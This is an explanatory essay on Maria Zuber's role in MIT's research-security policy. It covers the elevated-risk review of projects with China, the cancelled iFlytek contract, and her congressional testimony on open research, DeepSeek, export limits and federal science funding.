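In April 2019 Zuber and Richard Lester, an associate provost at MIT, announced extra scrutiny for projects involving China (including Hong Kong), Russia or Saudi Arabia. According to The Tech's *MIT instates new review process for ‘elevated-risk’ international proposals* (2019), a committee first checked a proposal for legal, financial and export-control problems. Lester could then ask a second committee to judge its academic value, and refer it to a new Senior Risk Group made up of himself, Zuber and MIT's general counsel. The group could approve a project with a plan for managing the risks, or stop it.

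Zuber said the group would consider the risks of both turning a project down and going ahead. It would also look at how the partners would share data and whether anyone could use the work for repression. MIT's *Risk Categories for Elevated Risk Reviews* (2024) adds the risk that a partner will gain access to unrelated MIT technology. According to MIT's *Elevated-risk project review process*, the review covers only formal agreements, so two researchers can exchange ideas informally without one.

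Zuber told The Tech that the process was meant to give researchers safe conditions for working abroad and "some cover in case anything goes wrong". She denied that the government had threatened MIT's funding but said it was much better for MIT to run its own checks than for federal officials to step in.

Some of MIT's partners were less enthusiastic. Ng reports in *Local academics fear fallout from MIT’s move to tighten vetting* that Hong Kong Polytechnic University said approvals might take longer. Some MIT faculty also worried about delays, although Zuber said most of the response was positive. She told Congress in 2025 that proposed research agreements with China had "slowed to a trickle". It's unclear how much the review contributed to this decline, because relations between the US and China had also worsened.

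MIT announced at the same time that it would not start or renew projects with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. It had fewer than five projects with Huawei, all of which could continue, and none with ZTE. In their letter, Zuber and Lester cited federal investigations into sanctions violations.

In *Written Testimony for House Committee on Science, Space and Technology*, Zuber (2025) said that MIT was the first US university to cut off research with Huawei, and that it did so after she received information in a classified briefing. But *MIT cuts funding ties with Huawei and ZTE citing US investigations* (Delaney, 2019) reported that Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Minnesota had already cut off future collaborations. Zuber may have been counting from a private decision before the letter. Her earlier claim in *Written Testimony* (Zuber, 2021) that MIT was "one of the first"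 is safer.

### The iFlytek contract

MIT's CSAIL signed a five-year research agreement with iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, in June 2018, before the review. The research was to cover computer vision, speech-to-text and human-computer interaction. One of the three MIT professors involved planned to work on health care interfaces, according to MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*.

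Speech technology can translate a conversation or transcribe court testimony, but police can also use it to identify a particular person's voice on the phone. Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch wrote that iFlytek had worked with Chinese security authorities on a pilot system that did this. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek and 27 other Chinese organisations on a trade blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

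MIT ended the agreement in February 2020, with more than three years left. WIRED broke the news in April. The Washington Times (2020), summarising WIRED's report, said the decision followed a review under MIT's tighter guidelines on funding from Chinese companies, and that some students and staff had opposed the relationship. Zuber told WIRED that MIT had concerns about "national security and economic security threats from China and other countries", as well as human rights issues, and that it took them "very seriously".

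Zuber's statement does not specify which of these concerns led to the cancellation, and The Washington Times reported no specific reason from MIT. Human rights are the obvious candidate, since iFlytek had been blacklisted four months earlier. But a 2018 White House report had also linked iFlytek to China's military modernisation, so national security alone could have been enough. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, praised MIT for "standing up for American values", which was his interpretation of the decision.

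Reporters found no evidence that MIT or any other university involved with iFlytek had directly helped create the company's technology, or had intended their work for use in Xinjiang, according to the Taipei Times (2019). But a partner could later adapt a basic advance in speech recognition for surveillance. A university can do little to prevent this once it has shared the work, which is a good reason to vet the partner as well as the project.

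### Open research and its critics

Zuber has consistently opposed a general ban on working with China. Giving what she said were her own views, she told Congress in 2021 that China was "arguably ahead of the U.S. today in some aspects" of AI, telecommunications and quantum information science. She considered this a reason to collaborate, because American researchers could learn from the work and find out what Chinese laboratories were doing. But she wanted both sides to benefit, and she ruled out projects that would harm US security or threaten human rights.

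Two months later she defended MIT's approach in a joint statement about a project on autism and neurological disorders. In *MIT response to Wall Street Journal opinion essay*, Desimone, Mavalvala and Zuber (2021) wrote that MIT had turned down some China projects, modified others and approved the rest.

She has also defended a Reagan administration rule that fundamental research should be open by default and that the government should classify whatever it can't safely leave open. She thinks the restrictions agencies have since placed on unclassified work create confusion. At a National Science Board session in July 2019, she called for uniform rules across agencies and more openness from law enforcement about the threats, according to Krinsky (2019), in *National Science Board Holds Session on Science and Security*.

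Foreign students are central to her argument. In 2025 she cited an NSF study that found 88% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States five years later. She called cutting off Chinese graduate students a "colossal mistake".

The other two witnesses at the 2025 hearing were much more worried about openness. John Sargent, a retired analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wanted the government to reject scientific cooperation with China by default. Jeffery Stoff, who runs a nonprofit on research security, estimated that American institutions had published more than 27,000 papers in five years with Chinese military or defence-linked organisations. He said that most of what China gains from American campuses involves no espionage or theft.

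Zuber agreed that there was very little espionage at universities. She suggested treating most violations there as breaches of research integrity and barring offenders from federal funding for five years. This doesn't answer Stoff's main point, because a researcher who openly collaborates with a Chinese defence university may have broken no rule. A review like MIT's is a better answer, since it can stop a legal project. But it works only if universities are willing to turn partners down, and Stoff thought many were not.

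AI also weakens one of Zuber's arguments. She told Congress that academic collaborations produce research that is "several, and often many steps away" from any product. In AI the distance can be very short, because researchers often publish working code with their papers. Zuber didn't discuss this. When a member of Congress asked about leaks of data that MIT had sent to NSF, she said a leak of unpublished campus work might give someone a head start of six months to a year, which is a long time in AI.

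### DeepSeek and the case for federal funding

Zuber's most detailed remarks on AI competition are about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In the same 2025 testimony, she said that US limits on chip exports hadn't stopped DeepSeek from building a system that was giving US competitors "a run for its money". She thought it irrational to assume that "defensive maneuvers alone are enough".

Zuber did not call for an end to the limits. In her spoken remarks, she said that restrictions "may buy us some time", but that the United States had to win "by running faster, not just by trying to trip up the competition". To her, running faster meant attracting talented people and funding research reliably.

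DeepSeek is good evidence that export limits don't stop a capable rival, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. It doesn't show how much further the company would have got with unrestricted access to chips, and American companies, not NSF-funded laboratories, build the systems it competes with. Zuber also pointed out that DeepSeek publishes its methods, but didn't explain why this mattered. She may have meant that Americans can learn from them, or that a company can be open and still compete.

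Two months earlier, PCAST had written in its farewell letter to Biden, *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025), that companies draw on federal research for new inventions and hire people who trained at universities with federal support. It concluded that corporate research would not keep thriving unless public investment kept pace. This is probably the best reason to think that NSF grants matter to AI companies, although PCAST was writing about industry in general.

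Zuber and the other council members signed the letter, which discusses AI only briefly. The council wrote that AI combined with automation could speed up discovery, and that nuclear power would be essential for meeting AI's growing demand for electricity. It also credited Biden with putting the use of AI "on the right track". It complained that Congress had not supported Biden's recent research budget request, while China's research spending had grown by 10% in a year.

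Zuber made the same complaint herself that March. Congress had authorised large increases for NSF in the CHIPS and Science Act but then cut the agency's budget for fiscal year 2024. She said funding was "now frozen" and that there were rumours of massive cuts for 2026. The subcommittee's chairman, Rich McCormick, said his staff had just received official word that NSF had no funding freeze and had made nearly 500 awards since January 20. They may not have been contradicting each other. Zuber was discussing the budgets Congress sets, so she probably meant that the total was flat, while McCormick was talking about whether grants were going out.

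She also argued that cuts could make research less secure. She said five of the nine employees at NSF's SECURE Center, which helps universities guard against foreign interference, had lost their jobs, and that perhaps one would return. McCormick said NSF as a whole had reinstated 84 of the 86 probationary employees it had dismissed.

Zuber had a similar concern about a plan by the National Institutes of Health to cap indirect costs at 15%. Indirect costs are the shared costs of research, such as buildings, administration and the staff who handle security rules. Zuber said MIT already matched outside research funding from its endowment, but that universities with medical schools and no endowment would be "out of business". She gave no figures for this. She also made the more modest and persuasive point that somebody has to pay for the staff who carry out any extra security checks the government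 demands.

### Federal policy since the testimony

The Trump administration has since promoted AI for science, most prominently through the Genesis Mission, while cutting much other research. *Former White House science advisor warns of lasting damage* (Hughes, 2025) listed health, weather, education, agriculture and space exploration among the fields where the administration had halted or eliminated funding. In 2026 MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, said lost funding was having a "huge impact on the talent pipeline", according to MIT News.

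Zuber's testimony came eight months before the Genesis Mission began. She objected to cuts to NSF as a whole and didn't say whether AI should take priority over other fields when money is short. Zuber advises Kornbluth on science policy, so she may well share Kornbluth's concern about training, but Kornbluth's statement isn't evidence that she does.
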